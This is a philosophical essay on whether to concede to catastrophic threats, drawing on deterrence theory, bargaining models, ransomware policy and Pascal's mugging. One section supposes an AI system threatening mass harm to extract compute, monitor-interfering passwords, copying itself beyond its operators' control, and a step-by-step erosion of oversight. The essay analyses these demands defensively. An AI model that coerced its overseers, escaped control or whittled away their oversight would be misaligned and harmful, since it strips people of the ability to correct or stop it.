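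Kavka thought this suited such choices better than expected value, which requires numbers, or maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probability, which gives strange results for threats. If conceding is certain to prevent the catastrophe, maximin favors any concession less bad than the catastrophe, even if the threatener is almost certainly bluffing. But if there is any chance that the threatener will carry out the threat anyway, the worst outcome of conceding is the catastrophe plus the concession. That is worse than the catastrophe alone, so maximin favors refusing.

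Under Kavka's principle, a government only has to judge whether a concession would make disaster less likely. It should concede whenever p is greater than r, provided the concession isn't itself a disaster. Conceding to a disastrous demand, such as surrender to a hostile power, makes disaster certain, so the principle favours refusal. Kavka used the principle to defend nuclear deterrence. He counted both nuclear war and Soviet domination as disasters, and thought war was less likely under deterrence than domination would be after disarmament.

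McMahan objects that Kavka's comparison leaves out the possibilities that deterrence ends in domination and that disarmament ends in nuclear war. If deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and an 8% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 12% chance of domination, disarmament has the lower total, 13% against 18%. If the chance of domination after disarmament is 30% instead, its total rises to 31% and deterrence has the lower total. The order of the four probabilities is the same in both cases, so someone who knew only the order couldn't apply the principle.

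McMahan prefers a rule that gives more weight to the worse disaster. He would choose a policy that made the worse disaster less likely even if it made the lesser one more likely by about the same amount, as long as the policy's other effects didn't outweigh this benefit. He admits that deterrence might be the better choice if disarmament made domination almost certain. This exception matters for threats in general, because someone who concedes accepts a certain loss in return for a lower chance of catastrophe. Kavka acknowledges that if deterrence made nuclear war very likely, avoiding disaster would be "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting the damage would matter more.

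Another problem with Kavka's principle is that it gives no weight to ordinary losses. A government that followed it would make any concession short of a disaster to reduce the probability of catastrophe even slightly. Precautionary rules used in environmental policy face a similar difficulty. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves results showing how hard it is to reconcile two versions of these rules with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends such results to cases of deep uncertainty and to values that people can't compare. Not knowing the probabilities therefore doesn't seem to be a good reason to ignore the losses a concession would cause.

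### Keeping options open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher introduced an idea, now known as quasi-option value, that supports conceding without giving catastrophes absolute priority. Quasi-option value is what people gain by learning more before they commit to something irreversible. The OECD says it arises when people are uncertain about the outcome, can't undo one of the choices, and have a chance to learn more.

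Suppose that damming a valley is worth 10 if people do it now and 9 if they wait a year. Leaving the valley alone will be worth either 20 or nothing, with equal probability, and they will know which by next year. If they had to decide today, each choice would be worth 10. If they wait, they can keep the valley when it is worth 20 and build the dam when it isn't, which gives an average of 14.5. The extra 4.5 comes from deciding after they know more and doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

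A government may be in a similar position when someone threatens to use a weapon that might not exist. If it pays for six months, it can use that time to find out whether the weapon is real, look for it and move people out of danger. It can stop paying if it learns that the threat is a bluff. If it refuses and the weapon is real, it can't reverse the deaths that follow. Conceding can therefore be the better choice even when its immediate cost is slightly higher than the harm it is expected to prevent.

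This argument works only for concessions that the government can reverse, and some demands are for concessions it can't. It may also assume too much about what the government would learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher were considering information that arrives over time regardless of whether anyone develops the land. With a threat, what each side learns depends partly on the target's decision. Refusing may reveal a bluff immediately, and conceding shows the threatener that threats work. The threatener can also use the six months to hide the weapon or build another. Delay is therefore safer in conservation, where no opponent can exploit it, than in extortion.

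### Russell and Hook on surrender

In 1958 the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated nuclear war in the American magazine *The New Leader*. According to BRACERS (2004), a catalogue of Russell's correspondence, Hook's "Foreign Policy for Survival" is dated 7 April, and Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" both appeared in the issue of 7–14 July.

Russell was a leading supporter of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which warned that humanity faced annihilation if the situation continued much longer. *The Quick and the Dead*, a critical editorial from the same year, describes him and his allies as defending life at all costs, through unilateral disarmament by the West and "even surrender if necessary". If annihilation was the likely alternative to surrender, surrendering could be the lesser evil even for someone who hated Soviet rule.

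Hook (1962) denied that these were the only alternatives. He thought the balance of terror might last until the two sides agreed on disarmament with proper controls. He insisted on controls because the Soviet Union had prepared for nuclear tests while claiming to observe a moratorium. He also warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead". In terms of the basic comparison, he thought p was lower than the campaigners claimed and r was higher.

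Some of Hook's contemporaries went further and said they would rather die than live under Soviet rule. McMahan replies that people who felt this way could still choose death after a surrender, whereas a nuclear war would also kill those who wanted to live. He cites Russell's "A Counter-Reply" for comparison. He adds that a nuclear war probably wouldn't save political freedom, because any government that emerged afterward would be authoritarian. These are good replies to people who simply prefer death to surrender, but they don't answer Hook, who expected the West to avoid both.

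The West avoided both nuclear war and communist rule during the Cold War, as Hook had thought possible. This shows that someone who surrenders to avoid a catastrophe may be giving up a future in which neither disaster would have happened. Russell may still have been right about the danger, since a policy with a substantial risk of nuclear war can end peacefully.

### Rewarding bigger threats

The main difficulty for this position is that if threateners know a government will concede when the stakes are high enough, they have a reason to raise the stakes, as with the schoolchildren at Maalot. Conceding may then be safer in each case but lead to more deaths overall. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a threat is five times as deadly when the government refuses, so a reputation for conceding leads to more deaths than a reputation for refusing if it attracts more than five times as many threats. If r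 is 0.25, the threshold falls to twice as many.

Defenders of conceding can reply that very few people can kill a million others, so few can respond to the incentive to make such threats. But their numbers may grow as weapons become easier to obtain, and people who only pretend to have such weapons can respond to the incentive too. A government might also concede once and then do everything it can to disarm the threatener. That would limit repeated demands from the same source, but others would still have seen that the threat worked.

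McMahan accepts that American disarmament might have made Soviet nuclear blackmail significantly more likely, but he thinks the Soviet Union would have had other reasons to hold back. The United States would almost certainly have tried to rearm, other countries might have built nuclear weapons, and the Soviets would have struggled to control a large and hostile population. These reasons could plausibly deter a state that wants to rule another country, but they would do little to discourage a small group that wanted money or the release of prisoners.

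A government could try to avoid the problem by promising never to concede while secretly planning to do so in a catastrophe. Kavka thinks bluffing is often promising, but he points out that it may fail when the bluffer is a group that decides collectively. His imagined superpower worries that its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or espionage, and most governments face the same risk. Even if a government kept its plan secret until a catastrophic threat arrived, conceding would reveal the plan to later threateners who learned of the concession.

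## The case for deciding by what is demanded

People who take the third position think a government should decide whether to concede by looking at what the threatener demands. A government can still refuse a terrorist's next demand after publishing his statement, but it may be unable to after handing over its weapons. Before conceding, it should ask whether it could reverse the concession, whether conceding would strengthen the threatener, and whether it would bring any safety.

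In the basic comparison, the last of these questions is about r, the risk that remains after a concession. The other two are about c and how much worse the next threat will be. Hook had doubts of this kind about surrendering to the Soviet Union.

### Concessions that make the threatener stronger

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the political scientist James Fearon studied disputes over things that are themselves a source of strength, with territory as the main example. A state that gains a province can use the province's resources to demand another. It might like to promise to stop at one, but both sides know in advance that once it is stronger, it will have reason to ask for more. In this commitment problem, both sides would prefer some deal to a war, but the weaker side can't trust the stronger one to keep it.

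Suppose a target holds something worth 100, and a threatener demands it in pieces worth 10 each. If the target refuses, they fight. The target loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and if the threatener wins, it takes everything the target has left. Each piece makes the threatener stronger, so its chance of winning rises from 20% at first to 50% after one concession and 80% after two. The table shows the target's expected loss if the threatener keeps making demands, both in this case and in one where the pieces don't make it stronger.

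| When the target first refuses | Loss if concessions strengthen the threatener | Loss if its chance of winning stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First demand | 30 | 30 |
| Second demand | 65 | 38 |
| Third demand | 94 | 46 |

If the threatener is certain to return, the target should refuse the first demand whether or not concessions add strength, but delay does far more damage when they do. If the threatener might be satisfied with one piece, the target has to judge how likely it is to return. Suppose the target would refuse any second demand. When concessions add strength, conceding the first demand loses 10 for certain and another 55 if the threatener returns, whereas refusing now loses 30, so conceding is better only if the chance of a return is below about 36%. When concessions add no strength, the target loses only another 28 if the threatener returns, so conceding is better if that chance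 is below about 71%.

A concession that transfers power requires much more trust and gives the threatener less reason to be trustworthy. To avoid a fight, the target would give up anything worth less than 30 before the first concession and as much as 55 after it.

Even here, refusing isn't always best. If the target would lose more than 80 from the fight itself, refusing the first demand would bring its total loss to more than the 100 it started with, so it would do better to hand over everything. The argument from future demands can justify a fight only if the fight is less bad than total surrender, and a fight with catastrophic weapons may be worse.

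Fearon's own model gives less reason for optimism about drawing a line. In each round, one state announces a new division of the territory, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each side's odds of winning a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round. The first state does best by demanding the most that the second will accept rather than fight.

In a simple case, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and each values the next round at 90% of the present one. A war would harm the second state by as much as the whole territory yields in one round. By Fearon's formula, the first state then takes 1% of the territory in every round, so a second state that began with half has none left after 50 rounds. If territory didn't affect military strength, the first state would take 10% immediately and never ask for more. When territory does affect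 strength, the second state gives up less at a time because it foresees the later demands. But it still gives up everything, because no single demand is large enough to justify a war. Fearon follows Schelling in calling this approach "salami tactics".

Whether the slicing stops depends on how much strength each slice adds. If small gains greatly improve the odds of winning, the side that starts well behind loses nearly everything. If they make little difference, the two sides tend to settle at a rough balance. In Fearon's model, war breaks out when a small concession would suddenly make the other side much stronger. He imagines two states divided by a river, where a state that loses control of its own bank could be conquered quickly, and gives the Golan Heights as a real example of such territory. A state may rationally fight over land like this even if it would give up a larger area elsewhere.

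Robert Powell, another political scientist, had modelled appeasement as a question of timing, in which one state decides when to stop conceding and fight, and the other decides when to stop demanding. As Fearon points out, Powell set the rate of demands and concessions in advance. In Fearon's model, the demanding state chooses the rate, so it can keep each demand too small to fight over. A refusal is therefore most useful just before a jump. In a long series of small demands, there may be no step at which fighting is clearly better than giving up a little more.

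### Why targets doubt strong threateners

Strong states often fail to get weak ones to obey. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the counting method. If targets cared only about whether a threat was real, a country as powerful as the United States should have succeeded more often. Pauly argues that targets often resist because they expect to be punished even if they comply.

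In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) models how reputation can lead a weak state to resist even a threat it believes, because giving in may attract further demands. The stronger state could overcome this by demanding less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that military strength worsens the information problems it faces in doing so.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, suggest a simpler reason for refusing. The target expects intolerable demands whether or not it complies, so it gains nothing by complying. D is large in Sechser's account because resistance today prevents demands tomorrow, whereas in theirs r is close to p, and the target would refuse even if nobody else heard about it.

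They tested part of this in March 2018 with a survey of 1,028 Americans. Each respondent read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States was militarily superior in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

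On five-point scales, Chinese superiority lowered respondents' confidence in China's restraint by about 0.2 and raised their belief in its threat by about 0.4. Because the effect on the threat was larger, respondents were more willing overall to give in to a stronger China. A record of keeping the agreement with Vietnam raised confidence in China's restraint by about 0.35, had no clear effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Cebul and colleagues suggest that superiority could have the larger effect on confidence in restraint when the threat is already highly credible, but their experiment can't settle that. Ordinary citizens considering someone else's islands also may not react like a government whose survival is at stake.

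Whether a concession would threaten a state's survival seems to matter a great deal to its decision to refuse. Phil Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* covers thirty crises between the United States and weaker states since the Second World War, and attributes failed coercion to the weaker state's fear for its survival. Haun thinks some American demands were so severe that conceding them would have put the target's survival at risk. This fits the third position well, since these states were responding to what the United States demanded as well as to what it threatened.

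Pauly studied four attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons, using government archives, interviews and captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. He found that targets often gave in when promises of restraint became more believable, but that more believable threats often weren't enough. By the late 1990s, Iraqi leaders had concluded that no amount of compliance would end sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose to be rid of the inspectors.

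The American and British governments took more care with Libya. They kept out parties who might have wrecked a deal, and privately showed Muammar Gaddafi how much they already knew, so that he wouldn't incriminate himself further by confessing. He gave up his nuclear programme in 2003. Eight years later, American and British air power helped to overthrow him. Pauly's evidence suggests that assurances helped to close the deal, but Gaddafi's overthrow shows how little they may protect a target that has given up a possible means of defence. Libya had no finished weapon, so we cannot know whether keeping the programme would have saved him.

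Iran is a partial exception to Pauly's argument. In 2003, frightened by the invasion of Iraq, it cut back its nuclear weapons work even though nobody had tried to reassure it. But it moved some of the work underground and continued it in more deniable forms. When a threat is severe enough, the target may risk relying on a weak promise while trying to concede as little as possible.

People who receive threats from criminals make similar judgements. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked files on 230,000 computers in 150 countries, and the attackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim to unlock them. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Pauly attributes this to the lack of any assurance that payment would unlock the files, and the attackers did make little effort to restore them. Some victims probably had backups or nothing worth $300 on their computers, so distrust can't be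 the whole explanation.

### The Unabomber's essay

Publishing an essay gives a killer much less power than territory or weapons would. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he sent or planted between 1978 and 1995. In 1995 he demanded that *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post* print his 35,000-word attack on industrial society. In return he promised to stop trying to kill people, though he reserved the right to sabotage property. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh recommended publication. The *Post* printed the essay on 19 September, and the two newspapers shared the cost.

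The threat was real, since Kaczynski had killed someone that April. The concession was literally irreversible, because the newspapers couldn't take the essay back once readers had it. But it gave him no new way to hurt anyone, and it left the authorities as free as before to hunt for him and refuse any further demands. Under the third position, a concession's irreversibility matters only if it takes away the ability to refuse later.

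It is less clear that the concession made people safer in the way he had promised. He sent no more bombs before the FBI arrested him the following April, but agents found a finished one in his cabin. He had once gone six years between attacks, so half a year without one proved little.

Publishing Ted Kaczynski's essay helped mainly because his brother David recognised the ideas and phrasing and went to the FBI. Investigators had hoped that a reader might do this. Potential imitators could see that a bomber had forced a national newspaper to print his essay, but also that this had led to his arrest. The authorities were lucky that he demanded publication, because if he had asked for money, his brother would have had no essay to recognise.

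### Three demands an AI system might make

An AI system that asked for publicity would be making a demand like Kaczynski's. Publishing its text could do little harm and might even reveal something about its plans, but somebody would have to check it for instructions for building a weapon or attacking other computers. Money is riskier because the system could use it to rent computers or hire people. A small payment that investigators can trace and a bank can freeze is therefore safer than an untraceable one.

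Computing resources and access to other systems increase the threatener's power directly. With more processors, an AI system could run more copies of itself or prepare its next threat faster. With the right passwords, it might interfere with the people monitoring it. Its operators can reverse these concessions as long as they can switch off the machines and cancel the passwords. They lose that ability if the system copies itself to computers they don't control, which would be the kind of jump in power that leads to war in Fearon's model. Before that point, letting it use isolated hardware for a while might be a reasonable way to gain time to look for the weapon. But the operators may not know how close that point is, which is a good reason to refuse well before they expect to reach it.

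The third kind of demand is for an end to human oversight. Many people would say nobody should ever agree to this, because the loss would be permanent. People who gave up control could not refuse later demands or search for the weapon. The demand also suggests that oversight still restrains the system, which would otherwise have little reason to make it.

But extinction is permanent too, and nobody would be left to oversee anything. If the system threatens to kill everyone, irreversibility counts against both choices. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.1 again, and losses measured as shares of the value of humanity's future, refusing loses half on average. Conceding loses a tenth, plus whatever share people would lose by living under the system's rule in the 90% of cases where they survive. Refusing is better only if life under the system would destroy more than 44% of the future's value. If p is 0.9,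 that threshold rises to 89%.

People will disagree about that share. McMahan expected Soviet rule to end, but an AI system that nobody could replace might rule for much longer. It might also treat people well, in which case the loss would be far smaller than extinction. Those who would always refuse can answer that if nobody can enforce the promise, r may be as high as p, and then refusing is better however mild the system's rule. The disagreement then depends largely on whether an AI system could make a believable promise.

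An absolute rule therefore seems too strong, but exceptions would be rare. The system would have to be able to kill everyone, and it would probably have to be willing to do so if people refused and to keep its word once they could no longer stop it. The case for refusing is much stronger when the threat is against a million people, because humanity could recover from those deaths, whereas permanently losing control would affect everyone who came later.

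A rule that forbids only the final surrender of oversight would also be easy to evade. The system could ask for fewer inspections, then for advance notice of any shutdown, then for a say in who monitors it. Each request might look too small to be worth risking a catastrophe by refusing. By the time the system asked people to give up their last piece of oversight, they might be unable to refuse, so they would need to draw the line earlier, at a step everyone could recognise.

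### Exceptions to payment bans

Lawmakers have faced a similar problem in deciding when victims of ransomware may pay. In 2021, North Carolina banned its state agencies and local governments from paying. A complete ban is hard to defend when a locked computer system endangers patients, so an obvious compromise is to allow payment when lives are in danger.

The objection is that attackers will then aim at whoever is exempt. Hospitals are already tempting targets because, as Pauly notes, victims who urgently need their data are more likely to pay. Suppose a gang can attack either a factory or a hospital, and each has a 40% chance of paying $1 million. If a ban lowers the factory's chance to 5% and exempts the hospital, the expected ransom from the hospital will be eight times that from the factory. The ban could still reduce the total harm if enough gangs gave up crime, but the hospital would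 be worse off if gangs switched from factories to hospitals.

A limit on the exempt payment would reduce this incentive. If the hospital could pay no more than $100,000, a gang could expect $40,000 from the hospital and $50,000 from the factory. But the gang might reject the smaller sum and leave the hospital's systems locked. Alternatively, officials could decide each case after the attack, so no gang could count on an exemption. But they would be deciding while patients were in danger, and gangs could reasonably expect them to give in. A gang could also create the danger on purpose, for instance by attacking a company that supplies the hospital's blood tests.

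In July 2025 the British government announced plans that are nearly the opposite of an exception for danger to life. They would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including the National Health Service, and by operators of critical infrastructure, but let other businesses pay after notifying the authorities. The ban protects hospitals only if criminals believe that ministers would leave a hospital's systems locked rather than pay, so it depends on the kind of pledge that Lapan and Sandler found hard to keep.

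These exceptions all depend on who would suffer, so an attacker can qualify for one by endangering more people. Under a rule based on what is demanded, a government might pay a limited sum but would never hand over weapons or control of its systems, which would give attackers a reason to ask for money instead. This would make threats less damaging, but small payments might encourage more of them. The rule also wouldn't change the demands of an attacker that cared only about gaining control.

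## How decision theory handles harms without limit

Most threateners want something far less valuable than what they threaten to destroy. If a group can kill a million people and asks for money, it seems obvious that the target should pay, and that the case for paying gets stronger as the group threatens more lives. Any decision rule that sets no limit on the stakes leads to this conclusion if only the size of the threatened harm changes.

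Enormous stakes can favour refusing as easily as conceding, because later threats may be just as large. Decision theorists also disagree about whether to count such stakes in full.

### A mugger with magic powers

Expected value theory compares options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Expected utility theory does the same with utilities, which are numbers that rise with value but not necessarily in proportion to it. A bounded utility function limits how good or bad an outcome can be, so beyond some point further deaths make almost no difference. The basic comparison has so far counted every death equally, so it has no such limit and is unbounded.

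*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes how someone might exploit a rule like this. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal life in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice.

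The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky argued that this doesn't solve the problem. On the account of probability he was considering, a hypothesis's probability halves with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the harm grows much faster than the probability falls. A person would dismiss the threat and keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI system that did the calculation. A philosopher could try the mugging on it as a joke, and tiny differences in probability would then outweigh the fate of the Earth in its decisions.

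In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he promises Pascal a reward in return for his wallet. At first Pascal is sensibly suspicious, thinking there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger would come back with ten times the money, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal sees a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and would use them to keep any promise he made. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, an expected gain of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. His mistake may have been to settle on a probability before he heard how large the promise was.

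*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) argues that Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger makes a threat, disappears if the target commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail, but that Bostrom's doesn't, because the mugger makes Pascal an offer. This seems too optimistic about threats. Some threateners will act whatever the target's policy is, and if the threatened harm has no limit, even a tiny chance of meeting one can justify conceding.

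One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths any more likely, since a mugger with such powers might kill people even after being paid. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. If so, refusing makes the deaths slightly more likely (p is slightly greater than r), and with stakes this large, a slight difference is enough to favor paying. But the target then has to count every other slight effect of paying, including its effect on later muggers.

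### Why the size of the harm doesn't settle the matter

Refusing is better when (p − r)H < c + D. Suppose that the later threats are as large as the present one, and let d be the amount by which refusing now lowers the probability of a later catastrophe. Then D = dH, and refusing is better when

(p − r − d)H < c

Conceding lowers the probability of catastrophe now from p to r but raises the probability of a later one by d. If p − r is greater than d, conceding makes catastrophe less likely overall, and it becomes the better choice once the harm H exceeds c/(p − r − d), where c is the loss from the concession itself. If d is at least as large as p − r, refusing is better however large H is, as long as c is greater than zero.

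The table uses p = 0.10, r = 0.02 and c = 1.

| H | (p − r − d)H if d = 0.05 | Better choice | (p − r − d)H if d = 0.09 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | Refuse | −0.1 | Refuse |
| 1,000 | 30 | Concede | −10 | Refuse |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | Concede | −10,000 | Refuse |

Conceding becomes better once H passes about 33 if d is 0.05, but is never better if d is 0.09. As H grows, the direct loss from conceding stops mattering, and the choice depends only on the sign of p − r − d. The target should then choose whichever option makes catastrophe least likely over the whole period. This is close to Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, extended to include later disasters.

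In this example, refusing leads to fewer expected deaths than conceding only if d is above 0.08. With a 2% risk from each later concession, refusing now again has to prevent about four later threats. Nobody knows how many threats to kill millions of people a refusal prevents, and a government could easily believe it was five when it was three. Larger stakes make a mistake worse but don't make the right choice any clearer. With eight billion lives at stake, refusing when d is 0.05 leads to 240 million more expected deaths than conceding, and conceding when d is 0.09 leads to 80 million more than refusing.

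The formula counts d in full, but if the catastrophe would end the future, d counts only with probability 1 − p. The threshold then rises from 0.08 to about 0.089, so refusing is still slightly better when d is 0.09. The formula also assumes that c stays fixed as H grows, which wouldn't be true of a demand for permanent control.

### Infinite harms

Some people would treat H as infinite. A threatener might claim that they can torture people forever, or the target might think that humanity's future could be infinitely long and count its loss as an infinite harm. Refusing then has an infinite expected loss if p is above zero, and so does conceding if r is above zero. Expected value theory can't compare the two, even if one carries a 90% chance of the harm and the other a 1% chance, because subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer.

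*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses this problem using the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a one-half chance of winning 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. The gamble's expected value is infinite, and the standard theory assigns the same infinite value to a one-half chance of playing it and to playing it with every prize doubled. The paper proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that a one-half chance of playing the gamble is worth half as much as playing it for certain.

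If the same method works for threats, an infinite harm ω behaves like a very large H. Refusing is better when (p − r − d)ω < c, and since ω is larger than any finite c, the sign of p − r − d again decides whether refusing is better. The cost of the concession could also be infinite, for instance if people gave up control of an endless future. Hyperreal numbers allow the two infinities to be compared, but someone would still have to judge their relative sizes, perhaps by estimating what share of the future's value people would lose under the threatener's rule.

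### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the view that a tiny chance of a large enough outcome outweighs any sure modest one "fanaticism". Many people reject it because they think a tiny chance of an enormous harm shouldn't decide anything. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, states the view for disasters as well as gains: for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

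Fanaticism is hard to avoid. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks favorable. He dies that night after accepting 50,000 of them, which left him with less than one chance in 10^21 of getting any extra life.

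Losing 1,000 lives for certain seems better than a 99.9% chance of losing 10,000. That seems better than a 99.8% chance of losing 100,000, and so on. A government that followed this reasoning far enough would give up 1,000 lives for certain to avoid a tiny chance of some vast loss. To escape this conclusion, it must hold that at some step a slight fall in the probability of a harm makes up for any increase in its size, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Otherwise, it must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

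*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) accepts the fanatical conclusion. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or fund research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that funding the research is better. He admits that this goes against his intuition, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If a government dismissed a 1% chance that a threatener would kill a million people, it would be ignoring 10,000 expected deaths.

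Wilkinson also argues that multiplying every value by the same number shouldn't change which of two options is better. If it is right to give up one life to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100, it should also be right to give up a million lives to avoid a 10% chance of losing 100 million. He shows that people who reject fanaticism must either deny this or accept that an imperceptible difference in probability can sometimes matter more than any difference in value.

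Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it can pay, so a fanatic who had just won would always want to swap the winnings for another try. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar problems arise even without expected utility theory. They also show, on weak assumptions, that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. They imagine our descendants giving up the chance to build a utopia and spending nearly everything they have looking for infinite value, even though they are almost sure it is impossible.

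Even a fanatic, who counts every tiny chance of disaster, doesn't necessarily have to pay a mugger. He must also count the chance that paying will lead to a worse disaster, either through later muggers or because the money could have prevented some other vast harm. He should pay only if these chances add up to less than the chance that paying saves the victims. When all of them are too small to estimate, he can't use fanaticism to decide whether to pay.

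### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

One way to avoid fanaticism is to use a bounded utility function. The simplest version caps H. Suppose nothing can be worse than eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive today. Wilkinson cites an estimate that a malaria charity prevented one child's death for every $3,710 it received, so five dollars could save about 0.0013 of a life. The target should then keep the money unless paying lowers the chance of the worst outcome by more than about one in six trillion. Bostrom's Pascal gave a figure of one in 10 quadrillion, which is far below that threshold. Counting future generations would raise the cap and make smaller probabilities matter.

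A cap on how bad harms can be is hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas find a lower limit on value especially implausible, since further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up. A cap also encourages extreme risk-taking. If humanity had spread to other planets and numbered eight trillion, and the cap were still eight billion deaths, a government would prefer a 49.9% chance of losing everyone to a 50% chance of losing eight billion people. Raising the cap would only move the problem to a larger population.

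It is also unclear which harms should count towards the limit. If all the suffering in history counts, enough of it would make a new catastrophe almost irrelevant. A government deciding whether to pay to save a million people would first need to know how badly life had gone in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies. Wilkinson regards this as one of the most serious problems for people who reject fanaticism.

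### Ignoring tiny probabilities

A target could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. With a threshold of one in a million, the target can dismiss the mugger no matter how many people he threatens.

The difficulty with ignoring improbable outcomes is that almost any outcome is improbable if described precisely enough. An attack might be likely to kill about a million people, yet the chance of exactly 1,000,417 deaths, or of any other exact number, could be below the threshold. A government that ignored all these outcomes would ignore the attack. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only those at either end, except to break ties.

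Even the repaired rule gives strange results near the threshold. A government following it would accept a risk of human extinction just below one in a million to avoid a risk of one death just above one in a million. If it also considered threats separately, it could ignore 10,000 unrelated threats, each with a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, and so accept a total extinction risk of about 0.5%.

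The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring small probabilities on the ground that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to make enough long-shot bets. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less convincing for moral decisions, because many people make them and some of their long shots will eventually succeed. His reply works better for charitable donations than for threats to kill everyone, since everyone shares one planet and its destruction can't be averaged out across them. But Monton's argument doesn't show that such a threat is safe to ignore, because having only one chance to avoid extinction could equally be a reason for caution.

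Someone might also be unsure whether to limit stakes at all. Beckstead and Thomas show that if he treats uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty and maximises expected utility across them, any credence in a reckless theory, however small, makes him reckless. He can avoid this by following the theory he thinks most likely, but then he gives no weight to the possibility that it is wrong.

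### Doubting larger claims more

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing what the target believes instead of how it values outcomes. *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), by Yudkowsky, explains the idea. If 3^^^3 people exist, only a few of them can be solely responsible for the fate of all the rest, so any given person is extremely unlikely to be one of them. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. It divides the probability by roughly the same number that multiplies the harm, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, and the target should weigh the threat only by the evidence for it. If that evidence is a million times likelier when the mugger's story is true than when it is false, the threat counts for about a million lives.

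Assigning lower probabilities to larger threats resembles Pascal's first reaction to the mugger in Bostrom's story. It makes sense because a liar can threaten a trillion people as easily as a thousand. But the probability has to fall quickly enough. If it halves whenever the claimed harm doubles, the expected loss stays the same. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can still get his money by naming a large enough number.

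Yudkowsky also shows how the leverage penalty can go wrong. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros). The target puts the odds at one in a googolplex. Even after the mugger tears a hole in the sky, the target doesn't believe he can save that many people, because no human could take in enough evidence to overcome such odds. Later, the target rejects a colleague's excellent theory of dark energy because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex of descendants. Yudkowsky finds this way of thinking unsatisfactory, but he can't see a better starting point than combining the leverage penalty with a complexity penalty.

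Other writers are more willing to disbelieve the mugger. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* recommends extreme confidence that he is lying or mistaken, but admits that assigning lower probabilities to huge claims would still permit some long-shot gambles. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. That advice seems wise when a calculation depends on a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, since people can rarely be that sure they have understood the situation.

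### When the threatener can really do it

Yudkowsky complains in *Pascal's Muggle* that people began to use his term "Pascal's mugging" for any proposal with high stakes, whether or not its probability was low. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a mugging without magic, based on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, but the chance that the victim's choice will make a difference is still infinitesimal. A threat from someone with a working weapon is a different problem, because the victim's choice is much more likely to make a difference.

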